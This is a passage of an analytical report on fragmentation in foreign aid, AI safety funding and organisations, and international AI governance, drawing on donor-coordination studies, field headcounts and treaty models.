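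Anderson tested whether real donors have such economies of scale using records from 23 donor governments, which start as early as 1984 and end in 2009. He measured how concentrated each donor's aid was with a Theil index, the sum of *s* ln *s* over all recipients, where *s* is a recipient's share of the donor's aid. Higher values mean more concentration. He then estimated how administrative costs changed with this index, controlling for the total amount of aid, the number and average income of the recipients, their distance from the donor, and whether they shared its language.

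Raising the index by 1.5 points would cut a donor's administrative costs by 37 to 48%, according to the two methods he preferred. That increase is large, roughly the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile of his sample. To achieve it, a donor that gave the same amount to every recipient would have to go from 84 recipients, the average in 2009, to about 19. The number of recipients usually had no significant effect of its own in the same estimates, so a donor that closes a few tiny programmes but spreads the rest of its money as widely as before may save very little.

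According to a research brief from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, Bigsten and Tengstam estimated that administrative costs would fall by about 20%, or $1.2 billion out of $6.1 billion, if the average donor reduced its partner countries from 100 to 63.

Neither saving measures the quality of aid. Administrative costs include the salaries of people who check whether projects work, so a donor could appear very efficient by dismissing them all. The figures also leave out recipients. Anderson notes that direct evidence of the time officials lose in meetings with donors has been hard to find, so the best data cover donors' costs, although most of the concern has been about the burden on recipients.

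### A moderate number of donors

More donors may also bring more ideas about how to use the money. Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?*, argue that this wider range of views can help select better policies. They expected countries with a moderate number of donors to do better than countries with few or many, and data on health aid and child survival in 110 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2010 supported this. They used the generalised method of moments, a statistical technique that researchers often choose when causes may run both ways, as they would if high child mortality attracted donors.

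Arithmetic shows why there might be a best number of donors. Suppose each donor has an independent 20% chance of bringing a policy worth 100, a second such policy adds nothing, and each donor imposes a fixed burden on the government.

| Donors | Expected value of the policy | Net benefit if each donor's burden is 5 | Net benefit if each donor's burden is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
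| 4 | 59 | 39 | 49 |
| 7 | 79 | 44 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 89 | 39 | 64 |
| 20 | 99 | −1 | 49 |

With a burden of 5, seven donors are best, and twenty are slightly worse than none. If the burden falls by half, the best number rises to ten, and twenty donors are still well worth having. So a country with "too many donors" may really have donors that are too much trouble. (The numbers are invented, and Han and Koenig-Archibugi's result doesn't show that seven is right for anybody.)

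*Harmony or Cacophony?* (2024) found different results at the national and local levels. Across 152 countries, donor fragmentation seemed to improve both child survival and governance. Within Sierra Leone and Nigeria, however, places with more donors had better governance but worse health outcomes. Perhaps a health ministry benefits from hearing several opinions, while a district clinic has too few staff to handle every donor's paperwork. But donors may also go to the districts where health is already worst, which would produce the same local pattern.

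Several donors don't necessarily watch a project more closely than one. In *Aid Fragmentation and Corruption*, Wright, Child and Xiao used records of individual projects in Afghanistan and found that aid from a single donor could reduce corruption significantly, while projects in places with several donors could make corruption easier. They link this to waste and leakage in infrastructure and physical goods. Afghanistan is an extreme setting, so the result may not hold for something like a university grant.

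The harm seems to depend on the recipient. *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, by Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, reports few negative effects on economic growth, school enrolment or the quality of the bureaucracy, except where the recipient lacks administrative capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Knack and Rahman's result for bureaucracies in general. Different measures of fragmentation might explain the conflict, since they can rank the same countries differently. The exception for weak administrations is consistent with the burden of paperwork, since the same 500 hours are a nuisance to one organisation and a serious loss to another.

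### The Paris Declaration

In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors accepted that fragmentation makes aid less effective. They promised to eliminate duplicated effort and make their activities as cost-effective as possible. They also accepted that a "pragmatic approach to the division of labour", with each donor using its advantages in particular sectors or countries, could reduce the costs of delivering aid. At a meeting in Accra in 2008, they agreed to discuss which donors should work in which countries.

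Aid became more fragmented between 1995 and 2013, as the average number of donor governments in a recipient country rose from 9 to 19. With multilateral agencies included, the average rose from 12 to 30, which increased the number of possible pairs of donors from 66 to 435.

Specialising is hard because donors have to coordinate their choices. In Anderson's example, both countries keep their $200 million only if the two donors choose different ones. If both donors choose the same country, it gets $400 million and the other gets nothing. Aid specialists call the favoured countries "darlings" and the neglected ones "orphans". A donor that specialises without asking what the others plan can easily create more of both.

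Anderson modelled how donors might divide recipient countries among themselves if they coordinated. His model keeps each donor's budget and each recipient's total fixed, and minimises the distance the money travels, counting distances as shorter where donor and recipient share a language. In the model, even a small difference in distance can make a donor withdraw from one country and concentrate on another. Donors end up supporting about 26 countries on average and 45 at most, compared with 84 and 134 in 2009. He estimated that this would save up to $2 billion a year in administration. In the journal version, *Aid fragmentation and donor transaction costs* (Anderson 2012), he put the saving at $2.5 billion.

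Donors have fairly clear reasons not to specialise in fewer countries on their own. A donor that leaves a country gives up some influence and public credit there, while part of the benefit goes to that country's officials, who have one less donor to deal with. Anderson says that his estimates don't amount to an overall case for specialising. Donors may value a global presence, and competition between them may improve their work. A government can still use his figures to consider whether being present in its eighty-fourth country is worth the money.

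### When each donor would rather the other paid

Two donors who agree completely about a charity can still fail to fund it. Suppose the charity needs $1 million, and each donor values its work as much as $1.5 million spent on their next-best option.

| | Net gain to donor A | Net gain to donor B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays everything | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| B pays everything | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
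| They split the cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 |

Each donor would pay the whole sum if it were sure the other would not. But each prefers the other to pay, so it can spend its own million elsewhere. Both therefore have a reason to wait and to seem less keen than they are.

If two donors to a charity can't communicate, one stable outcome is that each decides to pay with a probability of one half, and they split the cost if both do. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan, yet a quarter of the time the charity gets nothing. With five such donors, the chance of getting nothing is about 40%, because each relies more heavily on the others, as in Olson's free-rider problem.

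Some of this waiting does no harm. If A pays and B moves its million to an equally good project, the field loses nothing. The waste comes from delay, from projects that close while donors wait, and from the time charities spend persuading each donor that nobody else will help.

Donors can avoid the problem by agreeing on shares in advance. A large donor might announce that it will cover at most half of a charity's budget, so the others have no reason to wait for it to pay the rest. But this can leave the charity underfunded if the other donors are small. If they can raise only $300,000 for a charity that needs $1 million, a large donor that won't give more than half of the total adds only $300,000, and the charity gets $600,000. The rule works best with several donors of similar size, which AI safety doesn't seem to have.

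### Who pays for AI safety

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It is funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and that it is now giving substantially more. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* forecasts about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026. This would be about six times the 2024 figure, though the two may not cover the same kinds of grant. The forecast also appears in an appeal for new staff, where a large number could help attract applicants.

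Coefficient Giving also expects to move more money from dozens of other funders. Smaller funders include the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, warns that its amounts are often best guesses and that it may count some money twice. Double counting can happen when Coefficient Giving makes a grant to BlueDot, a training organisation, or when one fund makes its grants through another. According to the bulletin, this is unlikely to change the overall picture much.

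The fragmentation index depends on how much everyone else gives. If Good Ventures does provide $1 billion in 2026, the possibilities look like this:

| Total from all other funders | Good Ventures' share | Index if the rest comes from one funder | Index if the rest comes from very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 80% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| $500 million | 67% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

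The totals in the first column are hypothetical. But no matter how many small funders there are, they would together have to give more than $700 million to make the field as fragmented as one with three equal funders.

It also matters who chooses the grants. Suppose one foundation provides 80% of the money and very many small donors provide the rest, so the index is 0.36. If the foundation splits half of its money equally among four independent regrantors, each of them decides on 10% of the field's money and the foundation decides on 40%. The index is then 0.80 when measured by who decides. Conversely, dozens of donors who all follow one adviser act, for most purposes, as a single decision-maker. Coefficient Giving's work with other funders may therefore bring money into the field without adding much independent judgement.

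### More funders, or one application for several

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, calls for others to join it. It argues that efforts to reduce AI risks remain "profoundly underfunded", although leading systems already outperform experts on some virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. It expects new funders to help build a more effective coalition and to back areas and organisations that would otherwise lack support.

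Coefficient Giving stands to gain from new donors, because they may become its partners and every project they pay for frees some of Good Ventures' money. In the example with two donors, Coefficient Giving is A, asking B to pay. But it is also inviting others to dilute its influence, which makes the argument for more donors more credible, at least if the new donors don't simply follow its advice.

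People may be scarcer than money, though. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that perhaps most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because Coefficient Giving and other funders don't receive promising applications. Examples include policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, which set out how an AI model should behave. Coefficient Giving has started to look for founders itself, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and it closed an open call for proposals to make room for this. These accounts come from recruiting appeals, which naturally stress the shortage of people. If they are right, a new funder with experienced staff would be much more useful than one that brings only money.

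Whether an application is promising is partly a matter of opinion. If the main funder turns a project down and nobody else pays for it, it can look as though no good applicant wanted to do the work. If two funders each recognise a good project 60% of the time and judge independently, both will miss it only 16% of the time. More funders also make it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If three independent funders each have a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 27% chance that at least one will approve it.

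The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to get several judgements from one application. Several recommenders assess each applicant and state how valuable they think further amounts of money would be. Software combines their answers into a proposed division of the money, and the donors make the final decision. The fund has an interest in defending its method, but the saving for applicants is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, a charity with five separate funders spends 500 hours a year on them. If the funders shared an application but still required separate reports, the charity would spend 260 hours. If they shared reports too, it would spend 100.

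A joint process also lets donors settle who pays for what before anyone starts waiting. It needs fewer reviewers too, and they are hard to find in a small field. Müller notes that the people best qualified to judge specialised research often have ties to the applicants, so strict conflict-of-interest rules lead panels to choose reviewers who know less about it. But if the recommenders share a blind spot, a charity may lose all its chances at once, which is less likely when it can apply to five funders who decide separately.

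### How far the aid results apply

The average aid recipient had 30 donors by 2013, and few AI safety organisations are likely to have nearly that many. If there is a best number of funders, most of these organisations are probably below it, and another substantial funder would help them more than it burdened them. This is a guess based on health aid, and the best number could well be lower for a charity of five people than for a government. The finding that fragmentation hurts recipients with little administrative capacity probably applies best to AI safety, since a new research group may have nobody whose job is to write reports.

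Knack and Rahman's worry about hiring may also apply to AI safety, which has few experienced people. Coefficient Giving says it needs more grantmakers quickly. A new funder that hires its staff from the organisations it supports could do more harm than its grants make up for. Knack and Rahman's model implies that the largest funder has the most reason to be careful, because it pays for much of the work that would suffer.

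The aid studies don't capture the danger of relying on one funder. Suppose a funder has a 10% chance of leaving the field in a given year. A charity that depends on it alone has a 10% chance of losing its whole budget. If two independent funders each pay half, the charity has an 18% chance of losing half its budget but only a 1% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but most organisations can survive losing half their budget more easily than losing all of it. This protection depends on the funders' finances being independent. Two foundations whose money comes from the same company's shares could both run short at the same time.

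The size of the grants matters as much as the number of funders. If an hour of staff time costs $50, an application and reports that take 100 hours use up half of a $10,000 grant but 0.5% of a $1 million one. Small donors can add an independent opinion with little extra work for the charity if they accept an application it has already written for another funder and don't ask for a separate report.

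## The growing number of AI safety organisations

More than half of technical AI safety organisations have five staff or fewer, so they have few people to handle paperwork from several funders. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) first reported 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time staff, and 45 policy, governance or advocacy organisations with 489. After corrections, the totals were 629 technical staff, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 staff. In 2022, McAleese had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

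### Many small groups

The corrected technical list has 69 organisations, 39 of which have five staff or fewer. Three organisations closed in 2024, including one of the small ones. The remaining 66 have 604 staff, but the 38 smallest employ only 128 of them. Six organisations employ 210: UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the evaluation group METR, Apart Research and Goodfire.

Measured by staff, the fragmentation index for the 66 organisations is 0.97, the same as it would be for 31 organisations of equal size. The field is much more divided by employer than by funder, since a single foundation may provide half of the money or more.

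McAleese estimates that the number of technical AI safety organisations has grown by 24% a year and their total staff by 21%. At those rates the average organisation gets about 2.4% smaller each year (1.21/1.24 ≈ 0.976). This fall comes from newer groups being smaller, not from existing ones shrinking, because his calculation assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. It counts Google DeepMind, for example, as having 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. The 20 groups founded in 2024 or 2025 have about five staff on average, compared with eleven for the rest, though some of the newer groups will presumably grow.

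When the number of organisations grows by 24%, the number of possible pairs grows by about 54%. The 66 technical groups form 2,145 pairs, though most have little reason to talk to each other.

### What the count leaves out

McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and calls the final figures intuitive guesses. In a comment on the count, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, rather than the 10 listed. The commenter also noted that the list left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation labelled as a safety organisation. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

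Other errors make the totals too high. The first version listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Six organisations, including OpenAI and UK AISI, appear on both the technical and the non-technical list, so adding the lists together counts them twice. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 staff, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind.

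A newer mapping may settle some of this. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) is a contractor's account of trying to find every AI safety organisation in spring 2026 for MATS, a training programme that was expected to publish the results later that year. The contractor found many websites that people had started enthusiastically and then abandoned. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a simple headcount would include him four times. Even a single organisation can be hard to count, since McAleese gives the China AI Safety and Development Association ten staff, while the contractor describes it as a network with none.

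AI safety research has also grown at machine-learning conferences, mostly in papers with no identified link to a known safety organisation or funder. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three large conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did, or 16%. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, far too few to change the result.

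Most of the growth in conference research therefore seems to come from outside the dedicated organisations. A register that covered only those organisations would miss most of the people who might be repeating their work. (Conferences miss a lot too, since safety organisations often publish reports and blog posts instead of submitting papers.)

### Whether to found more

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the field needed more organisations because the existing ones were turning away people who could do useful work. He had recently founded one, Apollo Research, and warned readers that he was biased. Based on applications to Apollo and people he had seen other organisations reject, he guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, but admitted that he had no solid method. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within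 a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

Hobbhahn agreed that joining an existing organisation is normally wiser than starting one, but he argued for an exception because he wanted the field to grow tenfold in two years. He expected AI to transform the world fairly soon, and he thought a handful of existing organisations could achieve that growth in about four years but probably not in two. At McAleese's rate of 21% a year, technical staff would take about twelve years to increase tenfold.

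He also thought that little would be lost when a group failed, because many of its members would otherwise have done no safety work, and they could move to another group. He suggested a starter grant of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five people. At the top rate, a hundred groups of five would cost $150 million for a year. That is 15% of what Coefficient Giving expects from Good Ventures for AI in 2026, so a lack of money alone probably wouldn't prevent grants on that scale today.

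Hiring these people into existing organisations might save money, since those organisations already have managers and accountants, but it would also make them larger. Larger organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and a scandal in one project can damage the others. Gote and colleagues' finding that output per programmer falls as teams grow also suggests that size has drawbacks. Coordination costs are usually an argument against adding actors to a field, but here they support it because the alternative is a larger organisation.

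New groups also have overheads. If sixty people form twelve groups of five and each director spends half her time running the group, management takes up the work of six people, the same as in one organisation of sixty with six full-time managers. If each group spends 100 hours a year applying and reporting to one funder, the total is 1,200 hours, or about 1% of everyone's working time. Overheads in this example differ little between the two arrangements, and it matters more whether the twelve groups depend on each other's work.

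The main constraint may be a shortage of experienced supervisors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor junior ones. It also found that AI automation was raising the standard for new recruits. By one estimate, training programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. If a senior researcher leaves one organisation to lead a new one, these graduates can apply to more places, but the number of mentors stays the same.

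Hobbhahn answers that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that a new group doesn't need an original research plan because it can spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work. The argument is fairly persuasive for replication, which the race for credit discourages, but less so for deciding which new questions are worth asking.

The dispute has continued without much new evidence. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives researchers too much status relative to founders. Its author, who founded an organisation in the field, declares a conflict of interest and describes the piece as "a lot of hot takes". In a reply, a critic agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought the arguments weak, and asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind.

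Hobbhahn's argument that failures are cheap leaves out the risk that a new organisation succeeds at something its funders didn't want. He acknowledges that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI. He replies that an organisation with less than about $50 million probably can't train a model near the frontier, and that funders can choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. Both points help, but a small organisation can raise more money later. If one new group in a hundred became another OpenAI, its effects could easily outweigh those of the other ninety-nine, for better or worse.

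### Policy groups with similar views

New organisations add little variety if they resemble existing ones. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht (2025) argues that this has happened in AI policy. He says that many safety groups comment on the same broad range of issues with similar opinions, and that each does research, publicises it and lobbies policymakers. He blames a small number of early funders and recruitment routes, and the tendency of groups to copy whatever had worked for earlier ones.

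Leicht is mainly worried about politics. Outsiders see AI safety groups as one movement, so a mistake by any of them damages the rest. He cites SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Some groups campaigned hard for it, and he thinks most safety organisations suffered when the campaign backfired. A group that outsiders could distinguish from the others would suffer mainly from its own mistakes.

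He would like some groups to specialise in one subject or ally themselves with one political party, and others to do neutral research without lobbying. One group could work with trade unions on job losses while another talks to conservatives about security. He also wants safety groups to disagree in public. This would make them more independent, but a legislator who hears five incompatible proposals may find it easier to do nothing.

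Other advocates complain of the opposite, that the movement is uncoordinated and everyone pushes their own idea. Both descriptions could be accurate if the groups share a general outlook but each promotes its own bill. One organiser who tried to coordinate American advocates found that it helped somewhat. But telling groups what the others were doing was not enough to make them choose a common task, because they had different funders, principles and interests. Users of PROSPERO likewise registered their own reviews after seeing that similar ones already existed.

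All of this is the opinion of people who work in the field. A researcher could test it by comparing the groups' published proposals to see how often two groups ask for the same thing or contradict each other.

### How much technical work overlaps

For technical research, McAleese's list at least shows which groups work in the same area. He gives each organisation one category. Counting only the 66 that are still open, the totals are as follows:

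| Category | Organisations | Staff | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | 13 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 12 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 4 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 33 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| All others | 11 | 41 | 4 |

Only about 160 of the 2,145 possible pairs of organisations, or 7%, share a category other than "miscellaneous". The categories are crude. Anthropic, for example, counts entirely as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), although it does much else. Still, the low overlap suggests that the field is already divided into something like modules. Duplication is more likely among the fourteen small groups working on language models than among the three large evaluation teams.

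Organisations in the same category may not be duplicating each other's work, however, since ten interpretability groups could be studying ten different questions. Four subjects account for 73% of the conference safety papers: interpretability, training models to behave as intended, robustness to adversarial inputs, and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about control, and three are about biological risk. This could reflect crowding on fashionable topics, or just which papers these conferences tend to accept.

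Benchmarks provide the most direct evidence of overlap, since the best-known ones cluster around the same risks, but even these often give conflicting results about which systems are safe. Teams also sometimes reach similar results at nearly the same time. In September and October 2023, two teams, one of them at Anthropic, separately published work using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They studied different models, so the second result also partially replicated the first.

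A few such cases can't show how common duplication is. Hill and Stein could count races between structural biologists because researchers had to deposit their results in an archive before publication. AI safety has no comparable archive, and a team that abandons a project after being beaten to the result may leave no public record of it. A survey asking researchers how often this had happened to them would be an easy first step.

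### Forums, offices and training programmes

The Frontier Model Forum is one of several bodies that try to make coordination easier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to develop common safety practices, and created a fund for outside research with an initial $10 million, a tiny amount compared with their own budgets. The forum is a hub for a few large developers, so it does little to connect the small research groups with each other.

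Competitors can share some practices more easily than others. A company loses little by explaining how it reports incidents or arranges outside audits. Details of its cybersecurity could help an attacker, and a new alignment technique might also help a rival build a more capable model. Competition law can also limit cooperation. A forum may therefore need to publish some advice and keep the rest within a smaller group.

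Shared offices help groups coordinate more informally. Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI run them, and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, experimented with shared workspace and networking events in London in 2025. Sharing an office makes each link between groups easier to maintain, because people can settle a question over lunch, though it doesn't reduce the number of links. It may also make the groups think more alike.

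Training programmes also create links by placing new researchers with mentors from established organisations. *AI safety undervalues founders* names at least eight bodies that build the field in this or similar ways, including MATS, BlueDot and ARENA. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation. It therefore adds actors to the field while giving them a common background. MATS was also the lead organisation on 48 of the conference safety papers in the search, more than any other body.

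These programmes could coordinate better. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a candidate who narrowly misses a place at one usually has to apply from scratch to the next. With the applicants' permission, programmes could pass on to each other the names of strong candidates they had no room for. This would need little more than a shared list, and it could recover some of the talent that Hobbhahn worries about without creating another organisation.

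Groups can also share administrative work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* notes that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups. A group that uses such a service can stay small and independent without hiring its own accountant.

More than 50 organisations from four continents have joined the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in 2026 and has a workstream for coordinating policy. The coalition is too new for anyone to know whether its members will change their plans because of it. The other bodies also lack good evidence that they reduce duplication. They can report how many members, events and graduates they have, but those figures don't show what the participants would have done otherwise.

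### Foundings, closures and a reorganisation

New organisations are still raising money. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reported in August 2026 that Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google researchers, had raised $6.5 million and secured pledges for another $4.2 million. The nonprofit plans to build a system that combines human and AI judgement to check other AI models. The article describes AI safety as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash, but reports that researchers from different camps are starting to unite over the speed of AI development.

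Closures seem to be much rarer, with only three among McAleese's 69 technical entries. One, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appears on his other list as an advocacy group from the same year, so it changed its work instead of disappearing. The rate might be low because most of the groups are young and a list compiled in 2025 from active websites would miss many that had already failed. It might also be low because the groups are doing well, or because funders rarely close weak projects. If funders rarely close them, founding more groups would be less of an experiment than Hobbhahn hoped.

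Consolidation can also happen inside a company. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research work under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and moved senior members to other teams. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the company denied this and said its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety.

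The two kinds of work could reasonably be combined, because safety researchers and the people who train models often have to adjust to each other's decisions, and Thompson recommended a common group for this sort of interdependence. But Landau's argument for redundancy is a reason to keep them apart, since a safety team that answers to the head of research may find it harder to object to a model that the research team wants to release. Outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger at OpenAI. It would help to know whether its safety staff delay or change releases more or less often than they did before the merger.

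## The growing number of governments and international bodies in AI governance

Nobody can merge two governments, or order one to follow the other's rules, the way a company can merge two of its teams. An international agreement on AI therefore lasts only if each country would rather stay in than leave. Economists who studied pollution treaties found this condition hard to meet when many countries are involved, because a country outside the treaty still benefits when members cut pollution.

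### Why large agreements are hard

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce. The simplest form of the model has 20 identical countries. Each decides whether to make some effort, which could mean cutting pollution or requiring its AI developers to run expensive safety tests. The effort costs the country that makes it 10 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 3.

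A country that acts alone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so none does. But a group of countries will act together if doing so leaves its members better off. With *k* countries acting, each member gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*.

| Countries acting | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | (no outsiders) |

A group of three countries would lose by acting, so the smallest group that acts has four members. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so none of them leaves. A fifth country would not join, because it would get 5 as a member and already gets 12 as an outsider. In any larger group, a member that leaves saves 10, loses 3 and can rely on the others to continue. Four is therefore the only stable size, although each country would get 50 if all 20 acted.

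This argument does not depend on the total number of countries, so the stable group still has four members in a world of 190. Four members produce 20% of the possible gain when there are 20 countries, but only about 2% when there are 190.

A large group can be stable when countries have little to gain from cooperating. If each country's effort gave every country only 0.6, acting would be worthwhile only if at least 17 countries did it, and a group of 17 would be stable. But even if all 20 acted, each would have a net gain of only 2. Barrett reached a similar conclusion under more general assumptions, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that a treaty achieves much.

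### Penalties, payments and clubs

A country is 7 better off staying outside a working agreement than joining it, so a penalty of more than 7 for outsiders would lead every country to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalized outsiders by restricting trade in those chemicals with them. But the members must be willing to carry out the threat, and a trade restriction usually harms them too.

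A club can offer a reward instead. If members got something worth 8 that outsiders couldn't have, a country would get 58 inside an agreement of 20 and 57 outside it, so all would stay. The reward might be early warnings about dangerous models or access to advanced chips. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* mentions one possible way to provide chip access, Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. But chip access would encourage safety work only if members had to do that work to keep their access.

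Members can also pay others to join. Each newcomer gives the original four countries a combined benefit of 12 and needs only a little over 7 in compensation. If the four together paid 8 to each of the other 16 countries, all 20 would act. Each of the four would keep 18 of its 50, much more than the 2 it gets when only the four act. Side payments work only if the countries making them are already firmly committed, because any country that could withdraw would save both its own effort and its share of the payments.

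The model also treats all countries as equally important, which is clearly wrong for AI. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) note that at least until the end of 2024, only a few nations and large companies had the money and data to build foundational models. If each of two leading countries could give everyone a benefit of 6 by acting, those two would form a stable group by themselves. Kerry and colleagues think limits on military AI have to start with the United States and China for a simpler reason: no broader consensus is possible unless those two agree.

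With some dangers, one country with lax rules may undo every other country's precautions, rather than just adding to the total risk. This problem is closer to a veto than to free riding, and an agreement between two countries may not be enough to solve it.

### Overlapping institutions

Governments have responded to AI by creating many partial agreements rather than a single large one. The result is a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004).

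At least two international agreements affect who owns the genetic material of plants. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each country's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect new plant varieties, through patents or some other system. Both cover the same seeds, and neither organisation can overrule the other. A government that dislikes the rules in one forum can therefore press for different rules in another, a practice known as forum shopping.

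Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, describes regime complexes by their scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and tracks international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. In a later paper, Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred of these institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that the institutions form no hierarchy, cluster in Europe and differ little in function.

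Some bodies with similar functions may be duplicating each other's work. The OECD and UNESCO, for instance, have both adopted recommendations on AI ethics. But guidelines that look similar can differ in meaning. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of 84 sets of ethics guidelines. The guidelines seemed to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them. A second set of principles may therefore compete with the first rather than duplicate it.

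Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded fifteen prominent institutions and agreements themselves. They gave each one marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, and then calculated its orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored how widely each body admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for all countries. A third score, from 0 to 5, gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are some of the results:

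| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (then a proposal) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
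| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

One analysis concludes that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, would fill a gap because no existing multilateral body was open to every country without a test of values and focused mainly on development. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did.

The broad contrast is believable, but whether the place is empty depends on where one draws its boundary. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to everybody and scores +1.0, only half a point below China's own initiative, so changing a single mark would close the gap. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that others might score the cases differently and that nobody has yet checked whether independent coders would agree. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before any country signed WAICO's founding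 agreement.

### One central body, a linked network or neither

Some people think AI needs a single international authority. Kerry and colleagues name UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) as supporters of a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A single authority could set one set of rules and spare countries from following many negotiations at once. If ten bodies each held two week-long meetings a year and a country sent two officials to each meeting, attendance would take 40 weeks of staff time a year. The American government could easily absorb that, but it would be a heavy load for a country with three AI officials.

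The nuclear comparison is limited because, as Kerry and colleagues point out, nuclear energy, unlike AI, was never a broad general-purpose technology. Founding an authority also would not by itself remove the incentive to stay outside it. In Barrett's model, the authority would need to impose penalties, make payments or offer exclusive benefits, and governments would first have to agree to give it those powers.

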